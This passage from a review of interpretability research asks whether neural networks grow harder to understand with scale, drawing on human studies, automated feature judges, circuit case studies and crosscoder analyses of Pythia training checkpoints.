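The remaining experiments investigated the cause. In the third, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and visible workings no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible workings again made people worse at correcting the model, by about 0.35 standard deviations, when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant among those who saw one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from how unusual the apartment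 was. The results fit that explanation, though the experiments didn't measure attention directly.

These participants were members of the public who were new to the model. The researchers, by contrast, used the formula to devise the unusual apartments. They saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a hidden model. Visible weights therefore helped people look for failures in general, even though they hindered people who were judging a single case. Interpretability research on large networks is mostly a search for general failures, so the experiment is a stronger warning about showing a model's workings to its users than to auditors.

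The number of inputs may also matter for some tasks and not others. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to recognise the more accurate model, a result it contrasts with Poursabzi-Sangdeh's.

### Single units from image networks

A network that can recognise a thousand kinds of object is far more complex than an eight-input formula. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people could tell what individual parts of such networks respond to. There was reason to hope that larger models would be easier to read, because a network with more units might need less superposition. The study compared nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million weights, trained on one million to 400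 million images.

For each unit (a neuron or a group of neurons that share weights), participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then picked which of two new images activated it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of the answers passed the quality checks. Thirty different people judged each unit.

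People chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the size of the model or its training set made little difference. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model in the comparison. They also scored lower with synthetic example images, generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, than with ordinary photographs.

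The 80% comes from the easiest version of the test, in which the two new images were the most extreme in the collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the models with slightly less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and came close to chance when they were synthetic. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, which is only a small part of what the unit does.

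The result gives no evidence that networks become more legible as they grow, and little that they become less so. Units in the larger models were not much harder to read than those in the smaller ones, though there were more of them. Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between how many images activate a unit and how easy the unit is to interpret. This suggests that activation sparsity alone may not make neurons readable, although these models were not trained to have sparse activations. The study assumed that single units are the right parts to read. If superposition spreads features across many units, better-chosen parts might score higher.

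### Machine judges in place of people

Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders now usually use a language model instead, which describes each feature and tests the description on new texts, as GPT-4o did for the crosscoder. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines a feature's score as the share of correct predictions, so a judge that is right about 12 of 15 texts gives the feature a score of 0.8. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the two dominant systems are OpenAI's and EleutherAI's. OpenAI introduced the approach in 2023 with GPT-4 as the judge, and EleutherAI, a research group, made it about 150 times cheaper in 2024.

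By 2025, researchers often used human readers to check machine judgments. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) made the most informative comparison by giving people and a language model the same task, which was to spot the one text in five that didn't belong with the others that activate a feature. People were right 78% of the time when the other texts activated the feature strongly, compared with 20% for guessing. The human and machine scores ranked the features similarly, with a correlation of 0.85. People mostly found the features easier to interpret than the language model did, which suggests that the model was not relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% even with texts that activated them only weakly. Zimmermann's image units did not stay as interpretable at weak activations. The two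 experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but the contrast fits the view that autoencoder features are better units to interpret than single neurons.

Other checks are smaller or looser:

- *C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's judgements matched people's 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The match rate can look better than the correlation if most of the judgements are the same anyway.
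- In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated explanations of 40 features without seeing the automated scores. They agreed with the system about which explanations were good enough in 38 and 37 cases. These readers were specialists, but there were only two of them.
- *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-4o with people on 100 features. Most of their ratings differed by less than two points, which is a generous margin on a scale from 1 to 5, and the paper calls the results indicative only.

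An automated score can agree closely with people and still be a poor measure of legibility, because both can miss the same thing. Suppose a feature is active only on French texts but ignores most of them. A judge that reads a few of the activating texts will write "French" and do well on a test that mixes more of those texts with random English ones, even though the description poorly predicts when the feature will be active. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for this by generating new texts that ought to activate a feature and counting how many do. It found eight features with automated scores above 0.9 that none of the new texts activated, although in three cases the way the texts began may have been the cause. Some scores were also too low, since features that responded to at least 80% of the new texts but scored 0.6 or less tended to look interpretable on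 inspection.

Human studies can have the same weakness. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) criticises earlier ones for testing only whether a description fits the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. It estimates the fit across all inputs instead, which would be far too expensive with randomly chosen images. Choosing the most informative images cut the cost by a factor of about 30, and a statistical method for combining unreliable ratings cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

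### Feeling that one understands

Some recent studies asked people to rate explanations without testing what they could do with them. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining the parts of a language model, acknowledges that its user study relied on subjective ratings and short sessions. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) asked people with different levels of expertise to rate explanations from 1 to 5. For one of its two systems, comprehensibility averaged 4.08 among beginners and 3.75 among experts, who also gave lower ratings on the other questions. One of those questions was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's behaviour, but an explanation can seem clear without being accurate.

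People can also become more confident in a model without changing how they use it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were a quarter of a point more confident in the model's predictions, on a five-point scale, than people who had the hidden eight-input model. Yet they did not follow the predictions more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment. Ratings are still somewhat informative, since Lage and colleagues found that people rated rules as harder to use when the rules took them longer. But extra concepts made the rules feel harder without measurably increasing mistakes, so the ratings probably reflected effort more than understanding.

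## Case studies of finished models, from small to large

In a case study, researchers pick something that a trained network does, look for the parts responsible, and change those parts to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. If size makes networks illegible, case studies should explain less of what larger models do. To compare cases, we need the size of the model, the size of the explanation and the share of the behaviour that the explanation accounts for. Researchers measure that share in different ways, so the comparison is rough.

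### From GPT-2 Small to Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known circuit is the part of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) found that some attention heads detect that John appears twice, others pass this information on, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. When they replaced the other heads' activations with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for Mary over John. When they removed the heads that copy the name, backup heads did some of the copying instead.

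In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 Small. They studied how the model finds the letter for a multiple-choice answer once it has determined which answer is correct. The standard tools still worked, and the researchers identified a small set of heads and MLPs that produce the letter, but they could not fully explain how those heads find the right one. The heads seemed to use something like "the Nth item in a list", but this accounted for only part of their behaviour when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

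Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for features without choosing a behaviour first. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published. One feature activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When they set that feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

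But the largest autoencoder was far from having a complete list of features. About 65% of its features were never active in a large sample of text, which leaves about 12 million. Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, yet the autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. We would expect such gaps if, as Lillicrap and Kording argue, much of a capable model consists of facts that no short rule implies. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, OpenAI's Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured how much an autoencoder's omissions affect a model's predictions. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

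### How attribution graphs work

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, show how features connect to take a model from a question to an answer, which a list of features can't explain. The method first replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so a feature that matters throughout the model needs to appear in the graph only once.

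For an 18-layer model, this replacement gave the same most likely next token as the real model only about half the time, even with the largest transcoder. The researchers therefore make a corrected version for each prompt. They run the real model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each head draws on each earlier token) and the factors that rescale the activations. They hold these fixed and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLPs. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt.

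With the attention patterns fixed, the effects of features on one another add together. Suppose a feature for Texas receives a total input of 1.5 on a prompt about Dallas. In the graph, 1.0 of this might come from a feature for Dallas, 0.3 from the word "state" and 0.2 from an error term. An open-source version of the tool, *circuit-tracer*, computes the direct effect of every active feature, error term and input token on every other feature and on the output, according to its PyPI page. The researchers then remove the nodes that contribute little, group features with similar meanings, and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the real model.

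Anthropic used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activated features for Texas, which promoted the answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Haiku also selected a rhyming word before it began the line of verse ending in that word. These explanations meet the standard of legibility because the researchers predicted the effect of a change and then confirmed it.

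These case studies are also selected successes. According to the method notes in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic also said that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. This fraction of prompts is the closest thing to a success rate for a commercial model, but the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying.

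The graphs leave out several things:

- The attention patterns are fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why a head attends to one token and not another. For a multiple-choice question, it could show that a head copied the letter B without showing how the head found B, which is what the Chinchilla study struggled to explain.
- The error terms have no interpretation, so a path that runs through one of them can't be traced further back.
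- Knowledge Atlas notes that graphs are harder to read when a feature's job is to prevent an output.
- Each graph covers one prompt, and a reader has to compare many graphs to learn whether the model works the same way elsewhere.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have since collaborated on replications and extensions, which Neuronpedia hosts. Others have worked on the missing attention. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) start with an attention head that attends to a particular token and search for the earlier parts of the model that caused this. They split the output of each earlier part into separate directions, which they call signals, and remove the signals one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the head no longer attends to the token. Repeating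 this for each earlier head that sent one of those signals gives a circuit for the prompt, without a replacement model or a comparison prompt.

When Franco and colleagues applied the method to the indirect-object task, they found that no single circuit performs it. GPT-2 Small used different mechanisms depending on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, was sensitive to smaller changes in wording. The 2023 circuit is therefore closer to an average over several mechanisms, which can recover 87% of a behaviour across a set of prompts while poorly describing what happens on any one of them.

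### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, the month Anthropic published its graphs, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), the team compared autoencoder features with a linear probe for detecting harmful requests from a model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that adds up weighted activations and is trained on labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request that were not in its training set. No single autoencoder feature was good enough even on the training examples. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones.

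A feature labelled "harmful request" that misses unfamiliar harmful requests has the same weakness as one labelled "French" that misses most French texts. The features may still be useful as explanations, because the test measured how well they detect one concept, not whether the model uses them.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Someone who already knows what to look for can collect examples and train a probe. An autoencoder is more useful to someone who doesn't know what a model has learned, and a probe can't replace it there. This seems right, but it makes missing features a more serious problem, because a dictionary that lacks features for 40% of London's boroughs could also lack others that nobody thought to check for.

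### Circuits in the model's own neurons

Others have questioned whether circuit research needs the dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits of ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns to pick the neurons that most influenced this preference, then tested the circuits on 40 further pairs.

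They measured faithfulness by replacing every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit alone − preference with all neurons averaged) ÷ (preference of the full model − preference with all neurons averaged).

Suppose the full model scores the right verb 5 points above the wrong one, the circuit alone scores it 4.6 points above, and the fully averaged model scores it 1 point above. Faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 90%. Arora and colleagues also checked that averaging the circuit's own neurons eliminated the gap between the two verbs.

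About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Autoencoder features did no better. Earlier researchers had found neurons far worse than autoencoder features, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two choices. The earlier researchers had measured each MLP's output, which mixes its neurons' contributions together, and measuring the neurons themselves gave circuits about a hundred times smaller. The earlier researchers had also estimated each neuron's influence less accurately.

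This is good news for the legibility of an 8-billion-weight model, because a person could look at 200 neurons in an afternoon. But a circuit also includes the connections between its parts. Arora and colleagues started from the thousand most influential neurons and kept only the strongest connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. At five seconds per connection, reading them all would take almost six days without a break.

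They also repeated Anthropic's Dallas example on a version of Llama trained for conversation. The automatic search returned 257 neurons, from which the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

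The 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit, and people chose them because they made sense. The role of the other 234 is unclear. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they suggest grouping neurons automatically and improving the descriptions.

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit can pass the usual ablation tests and still explain little of the behaviour it is supposed to account for. Removing a car's battery stops the radio, but the battery is not part of an explanation of how radios work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore measures two further properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter for different examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

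They studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights on six tasks, including two-digit addition, the indirect-object task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of the model's parts with the most influence on the answer. The parts selected in at least half of the examples made up the task's circuit. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with single neurons. The table gives the results for the first of their two methods of estimating influence.

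| Parts | Share of a typical example's parts that are in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent because they contain much the same parts whatever the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of those in the model, which together contain about 115,000 neurons. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. Addition was a partial exception. Removing the parts that were in its circuit but not in another task's eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

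Circuits of single neurons are specific, but a task's circuit leaves out nearly all the neurons that are important in any one example. Li and Subramani tested on Gemma-2-2B whether circuits of autoencoder features could be both specific and consistent across examples. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and about a tenth as large, with 226 features on average compared with 2,242 neurons, but they were only slightly more consistent. On the indirect-object task, removing the 256 features that most examples shared didn't reduce accuracy, but removing each example's most influential features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that determine the name vary from one example to the next.

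A published circuit also depends heavily on the method used to estimate influence. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks shared only 23% of their combined parts, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. This fits the theoretical result of Adolfi and colleagues that fast searches tend to return circuits with useless parts.

Li and Subramani also followed the circuits through ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights whose developers publish its training history. Here they used a stricter definition, counting a part as shared only if it appeared in 95% of the examples. In the first 32 billion tokens of training, shared parts made up 44–67% of each example's circuit, depending on the task, which was the highest share they found. The share then fell, mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens, and for the rest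 of the main stage of training it was 7–19% for addition and 19–26% for the indirect-object task.

This seems to support starting with early checkpoints, when a model is simpler, but the early model couldn't do most of the tasks. Its accuracy on addition, the science questions and a question about the colours of objects stayed near chance for most of training. It jumped only in a short final stage on selected data, when addition rose from 2% to 37% and the colour question from 38% to 98%. The early consistency may mean only that the model treated every prompt in the same crude way. The indirect-object task is more informative because the model learned it early. A large circuit, with 30% of the parts allowed for each example, was important to that task from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage. After the final stage, removing the circuit did much less damage relative to removing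 random parts. Someone who studied only the earlier checkpoints would have overestimated the circuit's importance in the finished model.

### Splitting up the weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for structure in a model's weights, whereas the methods above look in its activations. They approximate a weight matrix *W* as the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, whose entries are mostly zero. This turns one dense step into many small units. Each unit combines a few inputs into one number, using the weights in a column of *A*, and adds multiples of that number to a few outputs, using the weights in a row of *B*. For example, a unit might compute 0.5 times input 4 minus input 9 and add three times the result to output 2. If input 4 has the value 4 and input 9 has the value 1, the result is 1, and the unit adds 3 to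 output 2.

The sparse product *AB* can't match *W* for every possible input, so the method minimises the average of ‖*hW* − *hAB*‖² over the model's actual activations *h*, subject to a limit on the number of nonzero entries in *A* and *B*. Researchers can then rank the units by their influence on a task and test them by ablation, as they would with neurons or features.

Yan and colleagues report that their replacements were as accurate as transcoders while using less than 1% as much data. At equal accuracy, the resulting circuits needed fewer connections to pass the same tests of necessity and sufficiency. They tested models from GPT-2 Small up to Qwen3.5-27B. In every model larger than GPT-2 Small, they replaced only one matrix, so the circuits describe one step of the computation. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once, but the small errors accumulated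 and they had to retrain the nonzero entries to correct them.

A unit with few connections is easy to write down but not necessarily easy to understand. The "input 4" in the example is an activation of the original model and may take part in many features, as superposition predicts. The method's advantage is that it works on existing models, whereas a model trained from the start with mostly zero weights needs some kind of bridge before it can explain a dense one.

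### Two effects of size

A larger model could be less legible because each part is harder to describe, or because it has too many parts and connections for anyone to read them all. The evidence for the first effect is mixed. Zimmermann and colleagues found that units in larger image models were about as easy to recognise as those in smaller ones. For language models, the most direct comparison is by Franco and colleagues, who used the same method on the indirect-object task in three models. They asked a language model to describe each signal, and counted a description as reliable if it fitted texts where the signal was strong significantly better than it fitted random texts.

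| Model | Weights | Parts in the circuit | Connections | Signals with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 85 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 76 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2.6 billion | 87 | 215 | 31% |

The share of signals with a reliable description halves between GPT-2 Small and Gemma, a warning sign that larger models may be harder to describe. But GPT-2 Small, Pythia and Gemma come from different developers, and Pythia does much worse than GPT-2 Small at nearly the same size, so size can't be the only cause. Signals in a larger model may also need subtler descriptions than the language model could write.

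Gemma has about 21 times as many weights as GPT-2 Small, but its circuit has almost the same number of parts and only 40% more connections. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", Gemma's circuit was smaller, with 8 parts to GPT-2 Small's 27. An earlier version of the method found 639 connections for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small and 7,086 in Gemma, but most of that apparent growth came from parts that the improved method could leave out.

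Larger models may reuse their parts more. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison highlights Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Anthropic also found that the share of features common to several languages was more than twice as large in Haiku as in a smaller model. The much smaller models that Franco and colleagues studied used the same components across languages, but the signals between those components were often language-specific.

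The second effect, the growth in the number of parts, is harder to dispute. Reading descriptions of Sonnet's 12 million active features at five seconds each would take almost two years without a break, and those features come from a single layer. The number of possible connections grows even faster. If each layer has a dictionary of 16,384 features, two layers have about 268 million possible connections between them, and all pairs of layers in a 26-layer model such as Gemma-2-2B have about 87 billion in total.

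Searching these connections now takes less computation than it once did. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) records a model's activations on many inputs and uses regression to predict each later feature from as few earlier ones as possible. This avoids testing each connection separately. On test cases with known circuits, the method was about as accurate as the leading methods that estimate the effects of interventions, and much faster. The paper applies it to models with up to 9 billion weights. But the method finds features that vary together, and two features can do that because a third drives both. A connection found this way still has to be tested by ablation, again one behaviour at a time.

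Explaining a chosen behaviour is therefore still possible in models with billions of weights. The explanations vary too much in kind to show a clear decline with size:

| Study | Model | Behaviour | Size of the explanation | Share it accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, 124 million weights | Naming the indirect object | 26 heads | 87% of the preference for the right name |
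| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Subject-verb agreement | About 200 neurons | Nearly all of the preference for the right verb |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Capital of the state containing Dallas | 257 neurons, 23 of them explained | No single figure |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Choosing the letter of a known answer | A small set of heads and MLPs | Partial, and worse with unusual letters |
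| Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | Various short prompts | One graph per prompt | Satisfying for about a quarter of prompts |

The simplest behaviour in the table, subject-verb agreement, has one of the most complete explanations even though the model studied is 65 times the size of GPT-2 Small. How completely a behaviour can be explained may depend more on its difficulty than on the model's size. But larger models can do harder things, and people mostly want explanations of those.

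### What the choice of behaviours hides

Researchers choose behaviours that they have a good chance of explaining. These usually have short prompts, a fixed template and a one-word answer, which makes it easy to measure the model's preference and to create a matching prompt with a different answer. None of Li and Subramani's six tasks requires the model to write a passage or work through several steps. People use large models for both, and a success rate measured on short templates is likely to overestimate success on these longer tasks.

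Nobody knows how many behaviours a large model has, so even with a hundred good case studies we couldn't work out what share of the model people understand. Case studies also can't show that a mechanism is absent. The Dallas graph, for example, can include only mechanisms that the prompt triggered.

A fairer test of the effect of size would compare several models from one family, trained on the same data, using prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. Researchers would apply the same method to each model and report every failure. Anthropic's team got a satisfying graph for a quarter of its prompts, which is a rough first estimate of the success rate, but for only one model and without random sampling. The models Franco and colleagues compared had different training data, and Li and Subramani's largest model had 4 billion weights.

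## Features found in the checkpoints of public training runs

Most of the case studies looked only at a finished model, which doesn't show when a mechanism appeared or what came before it. Outsiders can study this in a few models whose developers published checkpoints from training. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model, from the random starting weights to the end of training at about 300 billion tokens. The Allen Institute for AI and the BigScience project published checkpoints of OLMo and BLOOM, but these start later in training. A Pythia model processes about 2 million tokens per training step, so step 1,000 comes at about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through.

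### One dictionary for many checkpoints

If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, the features in the resulting dictionaries will not line up. The numbering is arbitrary, so feature 812 may respond to French in one dictionary and to chess in the next. Matching features by direction is unreliable too. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most features in Pythia-160M turned so sharply around step 1,000 that their old and new directions were nearly at right angles. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that dictionaries trained from different random starts learn partly different features. If a feature has no match in the earlier dictionary, it may be new to the model, or the earlier dictionary may have missed it.

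A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints at once. Researchers run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activations *hₜ* that each checkpoint *t* computes for a token. The encoder combines them into a single list of feature strengths:

*z* = ReLU(∑ₜ *Eₜhₜ* + *b*)

Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which uses the shared list to reconstruct that checkpoint's activations:

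*ĥₜ* = *Dₜz* + *bₜ*

Here *Eₜ* and *Dₜ* are tables of learned weights, and *b* and *bₜ* are learned offsets. Each column of *Dₜ* is one feature's arrow at checkpoint *t*. Training minimises

∑ₜ‖*hₜ* − *ĥₜ*‖² + λ∑ₜ∑ᵢ *zᵢ*‖*dᵢₜ*‖

where ‖*dᵢₜ*‖ is the length of feature *i*'s arrow at checkpoint *t*. This is the sparse autoencoder's loss added up over the checkpoints, with one change. The penalty on each active feature is proportional to the length of its arrows, so training shrinks an arrow toward zero wherever the feature doesn't help.

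Suppose the French feature from the two-neuron example has the arrow (0.2, 0) at an early checkpoint and (−0.5, 0.87) at a later one. A crosscoder can represent it as one feature with two arrows, so the feature keeps its number even though its direction has changed. The lengths of the arrows, called decoder norms, are 0.2 and 1. The relative decoder norm is the later length divided by the sum of both, or 1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.83. A value near 0 means the feature is mostly present at the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it is mostly present at the later one.

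### Measuring when a feature matters

A model can represent something without using it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) therefore introduced a second measure, the relative indirect effect, which compares how much a feature contributes to a task at different checkpoints. The main task was subject-verb agreement. One prompt is "The granddaughters of every customer", which should continue with "don" (the start of "don't") rather than "doesn".

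They score each prompt by *m* = log *p*(wrong) − log *p*(right), which is lower when the model does better. A feature's indirect effect is the change in *m* when the feature is set to zero. Suppose that at the last checkpoint, setting the feature to zero raises *m* from −2.0 to −1.5. The indirect effect is 0.5, so the feature was helping. If its effects at two earlier checkpoints were 0.001 and 0.004, the three effects add up to 0.505. Dividing each by this total gives shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

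These effects are made up, but the shares match those that Bayazit and colleagues report for feature 14623 of their Pythia-1B dictionary at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The feature responds to prepositions. It may help with agreement because the word "of" signals that "customer" is not the subject. Almost all of the feature's contribution came after 4 billion tokens.

The formula for the shares uses absolute values, so a feature that helps by 0.3 at one checkpoint and hurts by 0.3 at another gets equal shares for both. It also gives a tiny effect the same shares as a large one, so the researchers first select the features with the largest effects.

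Ablating every feature on every prompt would take too long, so they estimated the effects with integrated gradients. This method averages the slope of *m* as the feature's strength goes from zero to its actual value. They checked the estimates by ablating, one at a time, the ten most important features for each agreement subtask. For one subtask in Pythia at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the relative indirect effect had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ablation results, compared with 0.32 for the relative decoder norm. The decoder norm did slightly better in a few other comparisons but was less dependable overall.

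### From word endings to grammar

Bayazit and colleagues studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion weights each. They chose checkpoints by looking for sudden changes in each model's accuracy on grammatical agreement or in the similarity of its middle-layer activations from one checkpoint to the next. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. For Pythia they chose the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, the last of which is near the end of training. For OLMo they chose 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, and for BLOOM 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion.

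Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and covered one middle layer at two or three checkpoints. The researchers annotated only the ten features with the largest effects for each checkpoint and task, using the texts that activated them most. Some of their annotations for Pythia show a shift from particular words and word endings to grammatical categories:

| What activates the feature | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
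|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's test accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, before the last two features became important. OLMo's accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but its more abstract features, such as one for plural nouns that name jobs or skills, kept appearing until 3 trillion.

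In BLOOM, a model trained on text in many languages, early features often worked in only one language. At 6 billion tokens, for example, one feature marked the main verb only in English. Later features more often worked in several languages. To measure this, the researchers counted how many of their ten most important features each pair of languages shared. For most of the languages written in the Latin alphabet, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, but by 341 billion it had risen well above its starting level. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others, and most of the features Hindi shared were for punctuation and parentheses.

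The researchers found that features from early checkpoints were generally harder to interpret, and that many of the features that faded had no recognisable meaning. Grammatical categories that a person would recognise appeared later. The plan of starting with early checkpoints assumes that they are easier to read, which was not true in this study.

But the crosscoder also leaves more unexplained in the later model, which is the one people want to understand. When the researchers replaced the middle layer's activations in Pythia with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the model's loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion. They attribute the difference to the early model's already high loss, which left less room for it to get worse, but the crosscoder still misses more of what the later model uses to make predictions.

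The annotations cover less than 1% of the dictionary and come from the texts with the strongest activations. The researchers acknowledge that they are also partly subjective. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people who can recognise the strongest activations of a unit in an image model may do much worse with weaker ones. The trend toward grammar is therefore plausible for the most important agreement features, but it may not hold for the rest of the dictionary.

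### When most features form

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, including all 20 from before step 10,000. The largest dictionary had 98,304 features, and they tracked the decoder norm of each one. To check that the norm measures how strongly a feature is present, they trained linear probes at each checkpoint to detect whether each feature was active. The larger a feature's decoder norm was at a checkpoint, the fewer errors the probe made, with an average correlation of −0.87 between the two.

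Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random starting weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The rest began to form around step 1,000, grew either abruptly or gradually, and peaked at various later points. Most of these then lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints studied. The researchers found the same turning point in Pythia-160M models trained from two other random starts, and in a version of GPT-2 from Stanford.

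The model's loss falls quickly before step 1,000, when few of these features exist. Ge and colleagues attribute this early improvement to simple word statistics. They compared the model's predictions with the overall frequency of each token and with how often each token follows the previous one. The predictions quickly came close to both, and the loss approached the lowest value that such statistics can achieve.

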